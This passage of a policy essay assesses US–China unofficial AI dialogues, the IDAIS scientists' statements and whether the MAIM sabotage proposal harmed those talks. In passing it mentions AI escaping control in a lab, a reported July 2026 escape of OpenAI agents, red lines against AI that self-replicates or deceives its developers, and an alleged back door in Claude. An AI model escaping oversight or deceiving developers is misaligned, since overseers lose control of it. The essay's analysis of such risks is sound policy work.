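The most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that its purpose was partly to understand why the two sides define terms differently. An incident channel would need the same understanding. If American officials counted a model's escape inside a laboratory as an "incident" and Chinese officials did not, Washington could mistake Beijing's good-faith silence about one for concealment. Members of both delegations have also written about military AI,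 in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* and its companion pieces.

Two American participants, R. David Edelman of MIT and Ryan Hass of Brookings, looked back on the series in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. Edelman said the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thinks their advantage is that experts can spend a hundred hours on a problem that officials have no time for, and governments can then adopt the results or deny any connection with them. Hass described progress as jagged, because some meetings seem to achieve nothing and others achieve a lot.

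Their account supports the view that interests matter more than trust, at least as a reason to keep meeting. It is weaker evidence that the meetings change policy. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a claim that without the unofficial talks, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of Biden's meeting with Xi in late 2023. The claim is plausible, but by then ChatGPT had been famous for a year and both governments had plenty of other reasons to discuss AI.

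Hass also provided some evidence that the unofficial dialogues had not had much influence. He called the official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Experts from both countries had been meeting for more than four years by then, but whatever they had learned about each other's expectations did not prepare their officials for the first meeting where it would have been useful.

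### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the contributions of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. If the experts' agreement led Biden and Xi to affirm the same principle in November 2024, it would be the biggest success of any US–China dialogue on AI.

The timing fits, because the experts had been discussing military AI for five years. People who had recently held senior posts could also have told serving officials that Beijing might accept such a sentence. But the United States had adopted the principle as its own policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, so Washington did not need a private dialogue to come up with the idea. Neither president gave up anything he was known to want, since no government has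 said it wants computers to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

As in the Pugwash case, Americans developed an idea at home and then tried to persuade the other side of it. The dialogue may well have made the idea more familiar in Beijing. But without a Chinese official's account of where the advice came from, the claim rests mainly on the sequence of events and the word of an organiser who has a stake in whether the claim is true.

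In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that experts could next discuss extending the principle from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. No public evidence connects that idea to the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported in November 2026.

The 2024 statement also provides little evidence about the effect of sabotage threats, because it came four months before MAIM was proposed. It does show what unofficial talks might achieve for governments that have not publicly threatened each other's AI projects.

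### Five statements from scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve more scientists. Four of them started the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* records the first four meetings, and participants agreed on a statement at each one.

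| Meeting | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and rules; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its developers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
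| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, safety checks before and after release, AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyber and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors |

The Venice statement went furthest on enforcement. As published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it proposed that countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. This penalty would be much milder than sabotage, and would hurt a company's sales rather than its data centre.

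The Beijing statement is the most relevant to MAIM. A year before Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed to deter an intelligence recursion, Chinese and American scientists recommended a ban on AI that can improve itself without human approval. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the statement without being threatened. But it was not binding and included no way to catch a company that ignored it, which is the weakness Hendrycks and his co-authors see in voluntary restraint.

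The ideas reached people with some power. Participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers, and met officials again in Shanghai. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted that year's meeting, published a risk framework with red lines for uncontrolled AI research by AI, self-replication and deception. The laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose head also signed the Shanghai statement, and tested 18 models against it. The overlap in people and subject makes this the clearest sign of influence in the series, although the same ideas also appeared in Western companies' safety policies.

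The influence of unofficial dialogues is harder to trace among top leaders. In July 2026, Xi made his first known public remarks about the danger of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Its contributors doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean. In Chinese official writing, "human control" can also refer to preserving people's own judgement and authority in a society where AI is widespread. A leader may adopt the scientists' phrase but mean something else by it, as Brezhnev perhaps did.

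The London statement addresses a different subject. Its signatories expected people with very few resources to acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text in both languages, and neither version discusses attacks by one state on another's AI.

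According to the statement, the change came because cyberattacks had become the most urgent danger. By April 2026, AI could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. A critic of MAIM could suspect that the scientists had instead retreated to the one enemy both governments can safely condemn, but the published summaries of the earlier meetings show no discussion of sabotage between states that they could have dropped.

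### Eric Schmidt in Shanghai

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-wrote the MAIM proposal. In July 2025, four months after it appeared, he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which China's premier opened. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Schmidt and Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, both called for US–China cooperation to keep AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines, exchanges of people and work on non-proliferation. Before the conference, he was in a small group that met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Dan Hendrycks, MAIM's lead author, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that week.

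Supporters of MAIM can fairly point out that neither man's proposal shut him out of dialogue with China. A Politburo member was willing to meet one of the paper's authors, so the proposal cannot have been an unforgivable insult. Schmidt's remarks were consistent with the paper, which calls for rivals to agree on red lines and be more open with each other.

Critics can draw a different lesson from the same week. Concordia AI's summary of Schmidt's remarks mentions red lines but not sabotage, and an audience that hasn't heard the consequences of crossing a red line will understand it differently. A Chinese official who had also read MAIM's announcement in TIME, which called for promising retaliation, would have had to decide which message was the real one.

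The welcome probably reflects Schmidt's standing more than Chinese views of his theory. His hosts had good reasons to want a former head of Google on stage, and they may not have known or cared about MAIM. Schmidt also held no government post.

### Whether sabotage proposals disturbed the talks

Fifteen months after MAIM appeared, Edelman and Hass discussed the obstacles to their dialogue, and neither mentioned MAIM. Edelman blamed the ups and downs of the wider relationship. Xiao, who has worked with them on the Tsinghua side, published a list of obstacles in September 2026. It includes sanctions, export controls, American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, and a Chinese warning about an alleged back door in Anthropic's Claude, which led Alibaba to ban the model internally. She did not list threats of sabotage, but her essay appeared a day before the headlines about bombing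 Chinese data centres, so it could not have reflected the reaction to them.

A month after those headlines, Brookings held a public discussion of what the new official dialogue should do. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a practical conversation about testing and incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", starting with incidents already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Although China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, its report does not mention the proposed strikes.

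None of these accounts describes anyone raising MAIM or strikes in a private session, or cancelling a meeting or changing an agenda because of them. That is only modest evidence that the threats did no harm. Participants usually promise not to reveal who said what, and historians took decades to learn what one Soviet delegate thought in January 1964. Organisers who need both governments' goodwill also have little reason to publicise a dispute, and a Chinese expert who quietly declined an invitation would leave no public trace.

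The number of meetings is a rough measure of activity. IDAIS met three times in the year and a half before March 2025 and twice in the fifteen months after. The gaps between meetings grew from between four and six months to nine or ten months, but the organisers had announced the fifth meeting for early 2026 and held it that April. In March 2026 the head of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, took a delegation to Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The World AI Conference had 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A separate dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025 and still produced an agreed text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

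During the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a new workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, the kind of cooperation that sabotage threats should hurt most. Fourteen months later, the two governments agreed to create an incident channel. The workshop may have helped to prepare the idea, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a much more obvious reason for officials to want a channel.

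Even a sharp fall in meetings would have been hard to attribute to MAIM. Within three months of its publication, the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent, and Washington had announced that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas. Trump had also replaced Biden that January, which probably made an American delegation led by a former Biden official less useful for reaching the White House. Private foundations pay for some of the talks and could stop for reasons unrelated to MAIM.

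Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to. She wants them to be able to talk without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. These worries about what governments may do to participants would apply even if nobody had proposed sabotaging a data centre, though an official sabotage doctrine would give security agencies on both sides another reason to question people who attend.

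A different problem may be that the published agendas avoid the subject of sabotage. Pugwash was useful in the 1960s because scientists argued about the weapons that frightened their governments most. A proposal in Xiao's September essay could start a similar argument about AI. She suggests that the two countries identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. Experts working on such a list would have to decide whether data centres that train advanced AI count as protected infrastructure. American participants who favour MAIM would presumably say no, and their Chinese colleagues could question their reasons.
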